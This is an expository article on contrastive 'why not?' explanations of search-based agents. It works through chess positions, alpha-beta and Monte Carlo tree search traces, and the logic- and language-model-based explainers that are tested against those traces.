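# Contrastive explanations of why an agent rejected an alternative action, and how they are tested against search traces

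## Explaining a choice and explaining a rejection

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why A rather than B?" by citing a difference between the two. Philosophers worked out the idea in the 1980s, and researchers in artificial intelligence later applied it to agents. An agent is a program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program picking a move or a delivery planner picking a route. The action the agent took is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner asks about is called the foil. An explanation of why an agent rejected a foil can describe what is wrong with the foil or what the agent found wrong with it, which are often but not always the same.

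### One position and three questions

In a chess position with few pieces, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1, a bishop on c1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8, a knight on a3 and pawns on d5, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and there are 21 legal moves. The bishop can capture the undefended knight. The rook can capture the undefended pawn on d5, but it is the only piece guarding e1, so Black's rook would then give checkmate there. White can also move the king to f1, which neither wins nor loses anything.

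A chess program chooses an action by look-ahead search. It tries out each legal action in memory, then Black's replies, then perhaps White's replies to those. This builds a search tree, with actions as branches and positions as nodes. The program scores the positions at the tips, for instance by counting three points for a knight and one for a pawn, and carries the scores back up the tree on the assumption that each side picks its best action. The score that reaches an action is its value. If the program looks one move ahead for each side, capturing the knight is worth 3, the king step is worth 0, and capturing the pawn has the lowest possible value because it loses the game. The program therefore captures the knight.

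An onlooker might ask why the program captured the knight, why it captured the knight rather than the pawn, or why it didn't capture the pawn. These questions differ in how much an answer has to establish. Let v(x) be the value of a move x. The program chooses a move A only if v(A) ≥ v(x) for every legal x, so fully defending the knight capture requires showing that none of the twenty other moves has a higher value. To reject a move B, the program needs only one move x with v(x) > v(B).

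That one better move need not be A. Suppose the program evaluates the king step first and gives it 0. It then evaluates the pawn capture, finds that Black can checkmate by moving the rook to e1, and rejects the capture. The rook move is a refutation because it shows that the pawn capture is worse than the king step, which the program has already evaluated. Once the search is over, anyone can work out that the knight capture is also better than the pawn capture, since 3 is more than 0 and 0 is more than a lost game. But the program rejected the pawn capture before it had evaluated the knight capture. It also didn't need an exact value for the pawn capture, since "less than 0" was enough, and many search methods save time by stopping there.

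An agent can also pass over an action that is as good as the one it takes. If there were a second undefended black knight on g5, where the bishop can reach it, both knight captures would be worth 3. The program would have to break the tie somehow, and the answer to "why not the other knight?" could not be that capturing it was worse.

### What the foil adds

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave the usual illustration of how much an explanation depends on the foil. A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that that's where the money is. In the version in Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, the priest wants to know why Sutton robs instead of making an honest living, while Sutton explains why he robs banks instead of, say, corner stores. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of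 New York, Sutton denied ever saying the line, and a journalist probably made it up.

The priest leaves the foil out, as people mostly do, so the listener has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, studied how listeners guess. They gave 200 people fifteen short scenarios, in one of which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose the contrast they thought a questioner had in mind: Sally rather than Frank, opening the window rather than leaving it shut, or opening the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead. The chosen foils correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next). The fifteen scenarios were variations on only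 five everyday situations, so the result may not apply to chess moves. Still, it suggests that an agent asked only "why?" could sensibly default to comparing its action with whatever the questioner, having seen that action, thinks the agent could well have done instead.

Not every philosopher accepts that the foil changes the question. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means only "why P and not Q?". If P and Q exclude each other, this suggests that one can answer by explaining P and then pointing out that P ruled out Q. For example, the answer could give the program's reasons for capturing the knight, then add that it could not also capture the pawn because it gets only one move per turn.

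Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls this the exclusion model and raises two objections to it. First, facts and foils often don't exclude each other. We can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, and answer that only Smith had untreated syphilis, though Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from getting it too. Second, even when fact and foil do exclude each other, an answer that works for one foil can fail for another. If Johnson runs well at high altitude and Christie does not, the altitude of the track explains why Johnson rather than Christie won the race. It doesn't explain why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams is also an altitude specialist, although the exclusion model implies that it should.

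The race is the closer parallel to an agent's choice, since an agent that takes one action usually gives up the others. The checkmate on e1 explains why the program took the knight rather than the pawn, but has no bearing on why it took the knight rather than moving the king aside. Temple's reading has some merit, because "why not the pawn?" is a separate question, which the program could settle without reference to the knight. But someone who explains separately why the program took the knight and why it didn't take the pawn may never mention a difference between the two moves. The dispute isn't settled, since other philosophers, including Michael Strevens, have continued to analyse contrastive questions in terms of plain ones.

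If the foil matters, it must determine which causes count. In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, the web of earlier events that led to it. The answer to a contrastive question should cover only the part of that history that would have been missing had the foil happened instead. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains also helped bring him there, but it would have done the same for the other places, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than to one of them.

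Lipton objects by changing the story so that Oxford also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation still caused the trip to Monash and still would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test, but it no longer explains why he went to one rather than the other. Restating the test in terms of kinds of cause ("an invitation") doesn't work either. An invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the Monash invitation fails the restated test even in the original case, where it did explain his choice.

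Lipton's own rule, which the later literature calls the Difference Condition, requires a good answer to cite a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding cause for the foil. The Monash invitation explains the choice only if no invitation came from Oxford. Lewis compares the actual history with an imagined one, whereas Lipton, at least initially, looks for an actual difference. In the position with two undefended knights, the bishop takes the knight on a3, and someone explains that this knight was undefended. This explanation passes Lewis's test because that fact helped to cause the capture on a3 and would not have caused the capture on g5. It fails Lipton's because the knight on g5 was undefended too.

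If the program had used a random number to choose between equal options, the best answer to "why that knight?" might be that it picked at random. Lewis accepts that chance events have causes and that we can explain them, but he denies that we can ever explain why a chance process gave one outcome rather than another, because the two histories do not differ in any feature we could cite.

One problem Lipton leaves open bears directly on agents. His rule works well when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, but less well when there is only one, such as a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell. An agent's choice also produces only one actual move, since the program never captured the pawn, but its search may contain two actual cases. The program examined the pawn capture and found that Black's rook reaches e1 with checkmate. It also examined the knight capture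 and found that after the same reply White's rook takes the black one. Both examinations took place, so the difference between them is a difference in Lipton's sense. If the program never examined the foil, its search doesn't provide two cases to compare.

The problem with the pawn capture is also an absence, a missing guard on e1, and absences are hard to treat as causes because every move leaves countless things undone. Lavelle and Botterill argue in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* that a slightly amended Difference Condition can separate the absences that explain from those that do not. Here, the missing guard on e1 helps explain the rejection because the knight capture leaves that square guarded and the pawn capture doesn't. The failure to defend h4 doesn't help explain it, because neither move defends h4.

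Lipton also thinks people name a foil to fix the comparison and hold constant everything the two options share. There were twenty ways of not capturing the knight, and without a foil it is unclear which one the questioner is asking about. Lipton's example is a car belching black smoke. A complete account of the causes might not help the owner, since many of them also keep the engine running. If the owner asks instead how the smoking car differs from a healthy one, the answer will probably identify the part that needs repair.

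### Earlier choices and what-if questions

A foil can be something that never happened or something that happened on another occasion. The computer scientist Tim Miller, who has restated Lipton's condition in terms of formal causal models, treats these as separate kinds of question. "Why did the program take the knight rather than the pawn?" has a hypothetical foil. "Why did it take the knight today, when it took the pawn in the same position last week?" compares two actual events. The answer to the second question may be a difference in circumstances, such as the program having ten seconds to think today and only one second last week. That explains the change but not what is wrong with taking the pawn. With a hypothetical foil, the circumstances are the same for both moves, so the difference has to lie in the moves themselves or in how the program assessed them.

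A what-if question is a different thing again. "What would have happened if the program had taken the pawn?" asks for a forecast. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, draws the line this way: a contrastive question asks why the agent did something it actually did, with an alternative in view, whereas a what-if question is about something it did not do. (The word "counterfactual" is a nuisance here, because Winikoff uses it for what-if questions and Miller for "why" questions with a hypothetical foil.)

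In practice, a forecast often provides the basis for a reason. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) deliberately builds explanations from forecasts. Its agent draws up hospital rosters and incurs a penalty whenever it breaks a policy. Leaving a shift short of nurses adds five points plus one for each missing nurse, and splitting a nurse's days off adds three. To explain an assignment, the program constructs the case in which the agent did otherwise and looks for undesirable events that follow. This is reasonable for an agent that tries to keep penalties low, because penalties are the kind of thing that influences its choices. For agents in general, however, a forecast such as "Taking the pawn would have led to checkmate" gives the agent's reason only if the agent took the checkmate into account.

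### Five standards for an answer

Because of that gap, an explanation of a rejected action has to meet two separate standards of truth. It is faithful if it correctly reports what the agent's own decision process did. It is sound if the reason it gives is true of the game or task, whether or not the agent used it. Lewis's account of explaining as giving someone information about causal history supports the demand for faithfulness. If a program turns down a good exchange because a fault makes it overrate its own bishops, a faithful explanation has to cite the bad valuation rather than substitute a better reason. Lewis holds that telling people what they hope to hear has no merit in itself.

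An explanation should also cite a real difference, something true of the fact but not of the foil. The knight on a3 being undefended was not a real difference, because the knight on g5 was undefended too. The difference should also be relevant to the foil the questioner had in mind, as Sutton's was not. Lewis lists seven ways in which an explanation can disappoint, and several of them concern relevance. The information may be something the listener already knows, or the wrong sort of information, or it may leave a listener's mistaken belief uncorrected. Lewis also includes explanations that are true but that the explainer had no good reason to believe, such as a commentator's correct guess about what a chess program was doing.

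Finally, an explanation has to be short enough to use. A search tree can contain millions of positions, and a printout of it would be faithful and useless. Merhout and Inclezan borrow a rule from the philosopher Paul Grice, that a speaker should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. The foil helps with this. Winikoff describes an agent that fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee. Asked only why it fetched its own card, the agent has six things to report:

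- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had a card of its own
- a staff card was available
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop

Asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives two reasons, that it had a card of its own and that it preferred to use that one. Naming the foil, here the colleague's card, removes any reason that has no bearing on the choice between the two cards. If the questioner names no foil, Winikoff's method considers every alternative to the action taken and drops a reason only when it is irrelevant to all of them.

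The chess position shows how an explanation can be sound without being faithful. Suppose a cruder program considers only its own move and scores it by the value of what it captures. The knight capture scores 3 points, the pawn capture 1 and the king step 0, so the program takes the knight, just as the better program did. Someone asks why it didn't take the pawn, and a bystander explains that Black would have given checkmate on e1. That explanation is true of the game, separates the two moves, addresses the foil and takes one sentence. But it is false of the program, which never examined Black's replies and rejected the pawn capture because a pawn is worth less than a knight. If the knight is removed from the board, a listener who believed the bystander would wrongly expect the program to leave the pawn alone. The pawn is now the most valuable thing it can capture, so the program takes it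 and Black gives checkmate on e1.

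## What a search records about the actions it rejects

The bystander in the last example went wrong by guessing what the program had examined. A search trace can correct that kind of mistake because it is a saved record of what the search examined, in what order and with what values. But the trace of a rejected action is usually incomplete because many searches stop early, and the gaps depend on the search method. Alpha-beta search stops examining an action once it can prove that the action won't be chosen. Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures and takes few samples for actions that do badly.

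### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

Suppose an agent has three actions, and its opponent has two replies to each. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the agent.

| Action | First reply | Second reply | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1: 6 | a2: 4 | 4 |
| B | b1: 1 | b2: 0 | 0 |
| C | c1: 3 | c2: 5 | 3 |

As in the chess example, each side picks what is best for it, so an action is worth the lowest number in its row, and the agent takes A. Programmers call this rule minimax, and a program that applies it directly reads all six numbers.

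Alpha-beta pruning makes the same choice with less work. As Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains it, the search keeps two bounds as it goes. Alpha is the value the agent has already secured elsewhere, and beta is the value to which the opponent can already hold the agent in the position under examination. Once beta is no higher than alpha, nothing else in that position can affect the choice, and the search leaves it. If the search takes the actions in the order C, B, A, it goes like this:

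1. C's replies are worth 3 and 5. The opponent would pick the 3, so C is worth 3 and alpha rises to 3.
2. B's first reply, b1, is worth 1, so beta falls to 1. The agent can get 3 from C and can't get more than 1 from B, whatever b2 is worth. The search drops B as "at most 1" and never looks at b2.
3. A's replies are worth 6 and 4. Neither is low enough to stop the search, so A is worth 4, and the agent takes it.

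Suppose someone asks why the agent took A rather than B. The search dropped B by comparison with C, before it had examined A, just as the chess program rejected the pawn capture by comparison with the king step. The obvious answer, that A is worth 4 and B at most 1, is true but doesn't describe the comparison that led the search to reject B.

The trace also lacks the strongest objection to B. An expert would cite b2, which leaves the agent with 0, but the search rejected B because of b1 alone. An explanation that cites b2 is therefore sound but unfaithful to the search. The same thing happens in chess programs, where the move that ends the search of a position may not be the best one there but is good enough to refute the opponent's previous move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Best Move*.

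Incomplete records like B's are the normal case. If every position offers w actions and the search looks d levels ahead, the tree has w^d tips. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the number of tips that alpha-beta reads when it always tries the best action first:

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round d/2 up and down to a whole number. With ten actions and six levels, the minimum is 1,999 tips out of a million. Strong programs get close to this minimum because they usually examine the best action first. Plaat reports that they do so at more than 90% of positions. An explainer should therefore expect a bound rather than an exact value for most rejected actions.

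### The same choice in a different order

The order of the search changes the record without changing the choice.

| Order of search | Record for A | Record for B | Record for C | Tips read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 4 | at most 1 | 3 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 4 | at most 1 | at most 3 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

When the search starts with A, alpha is already 4 when it reaches B. It again drops B after b1, but this time by comparison with A, so the obvious answer to "why A rather than B?" is now faithful as well as sound. It also drops C after c1. C is worth exactly 3, but the search establishes only that it is worth at most 3.

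When the search starts with B, it has nothing to compare B with, so it evaluates both replies and records an exact value of 0. It then treats B as the best action until C replaces it. The trace contains b2 only in this order.

The order of the replies matters too. If the search had tried b2 before b1, it would have dropped B as "at most 0" and never examined b1. Chess programs often try a reply early because it worked well in other parts of the tree. Marsland describes two such methods, the "killer heuristic" and the "history heuristic". A trace may therefore contain a particular refutation because it was useful elsewhere, and a better one may have gone untried.

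Even the bound depends partly on which version of alpha-beta the program uses. Plaat distinguishes a "fail-soft" version, which would return 1 for B in the order C, B, A, from a "fail-hard" version, which never returns a value outside the limits it started with. The fail-hard version would return 3, so its record for B would be "at most 3". Many chess programs go further and test only whether each later action beats the best one so far because, as Marsland notes, proving an action inferior takes less computation than finding its value.

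An exact value is exact only for the tree that the program built. Marsland gives the example of a chess position in which White's bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal. Black can't save the queen, but can put four pawns in the way, one after another, and White has to capture each of them first. A program that looks eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, may end its search with the four pawns gone and the queen still on the board. Programmers call this the horizon effect. If someone asks why the program didn't keep its pawns and give up the queen at once, "because that loses the queen and this saves it" is faithful to the search but wrong about chess, since Black loses the queen anyway, along with four pawns.

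### What programs keep

A program usually discards most of its search tree. Plaat estimates that a program examining 100,000 positions a second would need 1.8 gigabytes to store a three-minute search, at up to 100 bytes per position. Programs instead keep a transposition table, a store of results that they reuse when different sequences of moves lead to the same position. Marsland describes each entry as holding a score, the preferred move, the depth of the search behind the score and a flag that marks the score as exact, an upper bound or a lower bound. Without the flag, a reader would mistake B's score of 1, which is only a bound, for its exact value. The program also overwrites old entries when it needs the space, so a position missing from the table may still have affected the decision.

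Most programs also search repeatedly, first one level deep, then two, then three, and use each pass to decide which actions to try first in the next. An action can therefore have several records from different passes. It might look best at depth three but be rejected at depth six, so a faithful answer to "why not B?" has to specify which pass it describes.

An older device, the refutation table, came closer to storing the reasons for rejection. Selim Akl and Monroe Newborn described it in 1977. For each move available in the current position, it held a line of play that was enough to establish the move's value or to show that the move was no better than the best one. In the small tree, searched in the order C, B, A, the entry for B would be b1. The table used very little memory. At 35 moves per position, Marsland's average for chess, a search six levels deep needed 35 × 6 = 210 entries. The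 table was meant to speed up the search, since a refutation that worked in one pass would probably work in the next, but it also held an answer to "why not this move?" for every legal move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Refutation Table*, modern programs typically rely on the transposition table and the killer heuristic instead.

Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, stores a score and a line of play for each move in the current position. A comment in the 2025 source code describes the line as "really a refutation" when the move fails. The score is less helpful because the program normally sets it to minus infinity for every move except the best, which shows that a move lost the comparison but not by how much.

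### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of an action by averaging the results of simulated futures. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) divides each iteration into four steps. In selection, the program follows a path through the tree it has built so far. In expansion, it adds a new situation to the end of that path. In simulation, it plays from there to the end of the game, choosing moves at random in the simplest version. In backpropagation, it adds the result to the totals for every action on the path. The program therefore records a visit count and an average result for each action it has tried.

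The selection step determines how much the program finds out about each action. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the standard rule for it, UCT, in 2006. The program picks the action with the highest score:

score = w/n + c √(ln N / n)

Here w is the number of simulations the action has won, n is its visit count, N is the total number of simulations from that situation, and c is a constant the programmer sets. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is a bonus for actions the program has seldom tried, and it shrinks with each visit. Suppose an agent has three actions, c is 0.43, and the program has run 400 simulations.

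| Action | Wins | Visits | Average | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 223 | 359 | 0.621 | 0.056 | 0.677 |
| C | 18 | 36 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.471 | 0.671 |

The scores are nearly equal because the program always visits the action with the highest score, and each visit lowers that action's bonus. B's average is so low that B needs a very large bonus to be chosen, and its bonus stays large only while its visit count is small. If the averages stayed the same, B would get its sixth visit after roughly forty more simulations.

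B's count of five visits therefore depends partly on the settings. For the simplest case, Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis uses a c of √2, or about 1.41. With that value and the same averages, B would have had about 30 of the 400 visits. The count also depends partly on luck. If B had won two of its five simulations instead of one, its score would have been 0.87, and the program would have visited it again immediately.

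A confidence interval gives some idea of how little five simulations establish. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. With p for the average, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.62 for B. The range for A is 0.57 to 0.67. The two overlap, so the simulations alone don't establish that B is worse.

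The interval is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent trials with a fixed chance of success. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that the results drift as the tree below an action grows, because the program chooses different continuations. The number of trials also depends on earlier results. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the formula suggests, since *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2012) calls the similar visit-count term in UCT a crude underestimate of the uncertainty in an action's value.

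Averages can also hide a refutation. In the chess position from the previous section, Black has 24 legal replies after White's rook captures the pawn, and only one of them gives immediate checkmate. If the program picks among untried replies at random, there is about an 80% chance that none of its first five simulations will begin with the mating reply. Browne and colleagues cite work suggesting that UCT does poorly in games with many such traps, including chess. Given enough simulations, the program would find the mate and concentrate on it, but an explainer with only five can't assume that the program tried it.

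UCT doesn't specify which action the agent finally takes. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) lists two common rules, choosing the action with the most visits and choosing the one with the best average. Both pick A here, but they can differ. Suppose an agent that goes by visits chooses an action with 300 visits and an average of 0.60 over one with 20 visits and an average of 0.65. The explanation "the other action did worse" would be false, because the rejected action had the higher average but too few visits to overtake the chosen one.

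The visit counts can also vary between runs. Baier and Kaisers (2020) note in *Towards Explainable MCTS* that two runs of the same program on the same problem can build different trees and reach different decisions, so an explanation of a rejection has to refer to a particular run. For an action with few visits, they suggest having the program say that it thought less about the action because it seemed less promising, and is therefore less certain about it. Both statements are accurate for B. An explainer could search B again, but the results would be new information about the game and could not have influenced the choice.

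### Actions dropped with little or no look-ahead

Alpha-beta is a form of backward pruning, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pruning* describes as sound because it never affects the result. Forward pruning drops actions because they look unpromising, so it can drop the best one. Some versions of forward pruning run a shortened search before dropping an action, while others use only features of the action itself.

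One version that Marsland describes skips any action whose immediate score is below the best value found so far, on the assumption that the opponent's reply will only lower the score further. Suppose C is worth 3 and the position after B scores 2 before the opponent replies. The program skips B without looking at b1 or b2, so neither can be the reason for the rejection. Another version keeps only the N most promising actions in each position. If N is 2 and B ranks third, the program drops B because of its rank, and it might have kept B in a position with fewer good alternatives.

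In 1986, Marsland thought these methods unreliable and advised against them. Plaat similarly says that simple forward pruning missed too much in most games, and that chess programmers went back to considering every move once their computers were fast enough. More careful versions are still in use. A March 2026 change to Stockfish, documented in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026), turned off one kind of forward pruning for quiet moves, but only along the best line of play found in the previous pass.

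The chess programs that Marsland describes consider every move at the first few levels of the search and use forward pruning only at deeper levels. The program therefore looks ahead some distance from the foil, but it may skip the follow-up that would have justified it. If a player asks why the program didn't sacrifice a knight, and the program had pruned the quiet move that makes the sacrifice work, the answer "It loses a knight for nothing" would faithfully report what the search found but would be wrong about the game.

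Learned move priors can have a similar effect in Monte Carlo tree search. *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews applications of the method in which a neural network guides the search. In programs such as AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, the network looks at the current position and gives each action a probability, called its prior, before the search has tried any of them. The selection rule multiplies the bonus by this prior:

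score = average + c × prior × √N / (1 + n)

Suppose c is 1, the network gives B a prior of 0.01, and the program treats the average of an untried action as zero. After 400 simulations, B's score is 0.01 × 20 = 0.20, while A's score is above its average of 0.62. The program has never tried B, and wouldn't until it had run nearly 4,000 simulations. Plain UCT would have tried B, given at least as many simulations as actions, because, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) explains, it tries every action once before it applies the formula. When the prior is learned, the network's training mostly explains the rejection, but the trace records only the resulting prior of 0.01.

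### Four kinds of rejection

A search can therefore record an exact value, a bound, a few samples or nothing at all for an action it rejects. There is no sharp line between too few samples and enough. C had 36 visits, seven times as many as B, but its Wilson interval of 0.34 to 0.66 still includes A's average. Each statement about B in the table comes from one of the searches above.

| Kind of rejection | What the trace contains | What an explainer may truthfully say | What the trace does not support |
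|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly valued | A value from a complete search to a fixed depth | "At the depth searched, B was worth 0 and A was worth 4." | That B would still be worth 0 if the program looked further ahead |
| Bounded | A limit, and the reply that was enough to set it | "The reply b1 held B to at most 1, and C was already worth 3." | That b1 is the best reply, that B is worth exactly 1, or that the search dropped B by comparing it with A |
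| Thinly sampled | A small visit count and an unreliable average | "B won one of five simulations, so the program gave it little further attention." | That B is a bad action, or that the program found a specific refutation |
| Never expanded | At most a preliminary score, a rank or a prior | "The program gave B a prior of 1% and never tried it." | That any consequence of B was the reason for rejecting it |

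## The view that the reason must come from the recorded search

Some researchers hold that an explainer should take its reasons only from records like these. They argue that the decision came from the search, so anything the search didn't examine can't have been a reason for it. On this view, an explainer may cite b1 against B in the small tree but not the stronger reply b2, because the search stopped at b1.

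The argument is most persuasive when the agent is wrong. Suppose a delivery planner rejects the shortest route because its map wrongly marks a bridge as closed. An explainer with a correct map would find nothing wrong with that route and might cite a minor advantage of the chosen route. The trace would show that every simulated journey over the bridge failed, which is what a person needs to know to correct the map.

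### Baier and Kaisers's programme

Baier and Kaisers, in *Explainable Search* (2020), turned this view into a research programme. They contrast agents that search with trained agents that go straight from a situation to an action. A trained agent may assign a higher value to one action than another, but training doesn't preserve the reasons why. A searching agent can keep its search tree, which records the futures it simulated and the replies it expected.

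They also list six difficulties, most of which concern the person asking. One answer usually prompts another question, so the explanation has to be a conversation. The person must also be able to inform the program, because a grandmaster may see something it missed. Over many games, the agent has to keep track of what the person already understands. It may also have to consider, while still searching, whether an action will be easy to explain. The last two difficulties concern the search record. Many programs use a neural network to evaluate positions, so the search tree contains the network's evaluations but not the reasons for them. The search may also have skipped the action that would supply the best reason.

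In their follow-up paper, Baier and Kaisers describe a working "why not" command for the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough. The command first shows the most likely continuation after the chosen move (the fact) and after the rejected one (the foil). It then compares how often certain events, such as the capture of a particular piece, happen in each branch.

In the earlier Monte Carlo example, A had 359 visits and B had 5. Suppose the agent loses a certain piece in 72 of the simulations that begin with A (20%) and in 4 of those that begin with B (80%). This is a difference between fact and foil in Lipton's sense, and both figures come from the search. But the Wilson interval for 4 out of 5 is about 0.38 to 0.96, so the explainer should give the counts as well as the percentages. To account for this kind of uncertainty when comparing the values of moves, Baier and Kaisers' program uses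 confidence intervals to sort moves into those that may equal the best one, those that are probably worse and those that are definitely worse.

### Translating a question into logic

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for a planner that assigns passengers to shared vehicles. Whenever a passenger requests a trip, the planner runs a Monte Carlo tree search over the available vehicles and simulates the requests that might follow. Suppose it picks vehicle 3, and a dispatcher asks why it didn't pick vehicle 1, which is closer. The explainer works in four steps:

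1. It classifies the question. The dispatcher fills in a template, such as "Why wasn't [passenger] assigned to [another vehicle]?", and the template shows whether the question is about the chosen plan, about an alternative, or a request to explore an alternative further.
2. It translates the question into computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching futures.
3. It tests the resulting formulas on the search tree.
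4. It puts the results into sentences with a second set of templates.

One of the formulas for a why-not question is

AG (v_o ≤ v_c)

Here v_o is the number of passengers in vehicle 1 and v_c is its capacity. A means "on every branch" and G means "at every point along the branch", so the formula means that vehicle 1 never has more passengers than seats, whatever happens. If E replaced A, the condition would have to hold on at least one branch, and if F replaced G, it would have to hold at some point along each branch. The formula AG (t_est ≤ t_d + t_a) means that the estimated drop-off time is never later than the requested time plus an allowance.

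The explainer tests the capacity formula first because capacity is a hard limit. If vehicle 1 passes, the explainer tests the punctuality formulas. Whenever a formula fails, the explainer records where it failed and by how much. Suppose the tree contains 40 situations that follow from choosing vehicle 1. The vehicle never exceeds its capacity, but it is late in 12 of them, by 6 to 20 minutes. The explainer would answer that vehicle 1 has about a 30% probability of dropping the passenger off late, and would also give the average delay and the range.

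"On every branch" covers only the branches the search built. If the search tried vehicle 1 five times, the capacity formula may hold only because none of the five simulations happened to fill the vehicle.

The formulas are also strict, since a single late arrival makes the punctuality formula false. In a sample answer from An and colleagues, the recommended vehicle is late in about 10% of the simulated situations and the rejected one in 30%. The fact and the foil can therefore both fail the formula, in which case they differ in how often the vehicle is late rather than in whether the formula holds.

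A statement can also be true of the tree without being a reason for the decision. The longer version of *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* includes a formula that limits a vehicle to a reasonable number of stops, but the planner's reward depends on how many passengers it serves and how punctually, and has no term for stops. "Vehicle 1 would make too many stops" could be true of the tree, yet the stops would have affected the choice only by causing delays or preventing other trips.

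### Tests of the logic-based explainers

An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate the explanations in five scenarios and, for comparison, a map of the vehicles and a picture of the search tree. The written explanations got higher average ratings for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. Answers to why-not questions scored 4.28 out of 5 for detail, close to the 4.33 for questions about the chosen plan. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show whether the participants understood the planner correctly.

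Templates restrict what a dispatcher can ask. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds language models. One model sorts a freely worded question into one of 26 types, and another writes the logic for it. Ordinary code then extracts the evidence, which, depending on the question, may be a value from a single node, an average over many nodes, or a comparison of two branches. A final model writes the answer from the results. The language models control what is looked up and how the answer is worded, but the facts about the decision are supposed to come from the tree.

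To test the system, the researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and ran each question three times. They compared the system with language models that answered directly. For automatic measures, they used FactCC, which checks whether one text is factually consistent with another, and BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning.

| System | FactCC, one attempt | BERTScore, one attempt | FactCC, three attempts | BERTScore, three attempts |
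|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.77% | 6.15% | 34.62% | 12.31% |
| Llama 3.1 with the logic system | 67.88% | 86.54% | 83.27% | 97.50% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.31% | 40.00% | 51.15% | 55.77% |
| GPT-4 with the logic system | 72.12% | 88.46% | 81.35% | 94.81% |

The improvement is large for both models, although the better system still scored below 73% for factual consistency on one attempt. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the logic, since the researchers didn't test a language model that had the same evidence but not the logic. Both measures also depend on the reference answers. They can detect a wrong delay or vehicle, but not whether the delay made the planner reject the vehicle.

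*LogiEx* (2026) describes a similar system that can also start a new search to answer a what-if question. The paper reports that the system's explanations scored up to 7.9 times as high on BERTScore and 1.6 times as high on FactCC as those from language models alone, and that practitioners preferred them to the alternatives. Both ratios match the 2025 results for three attempts, where the BERTScore ratio came from Llama and the FactCC ratio from GPT-4.

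All these systems need someone to choose the variables and limits for each new planning problem. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) instead has a language model interpret the question and find the relevant part of the tree.

### Evidence from search enhancements

Writing formulas for every problem isn't practical in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) wanted an explainer that would work there without knowledge of the particular game. They used search enhancements, which are additions designed to make Monte Carlo tree search stronger. Many of these also save information that the basic search doesn't.

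One enhancement keeps bounds on the worst and best results still possible after each move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When the two bounds are equal, the program has proved the result. In one Connect Four position, the bounds showed that a rejected move was a proven loss, even though the agent had tried it five times with an average of 0.2, slightly better than even. This partly solves the problem of averages that hide a refutation, because the trace now records that a refutation exists.

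Other enhancements record how well a move does in general. In one Breakthrough position, the agent chose E4-D5 over C6-B7. Across all simulated positions, E4-D5 averaged only 0.28, compared with 0.50 for C6-B7. As a reply to the opponent's last move, however, E4-D5 averaged 0.72 and C6-B7 averaged 0.48. If an onlooker asked why the agent didn't play C6-B7, which usually does better, the explainer could answer that E4-D5 is unusually good as a reply to the opponent's last move.

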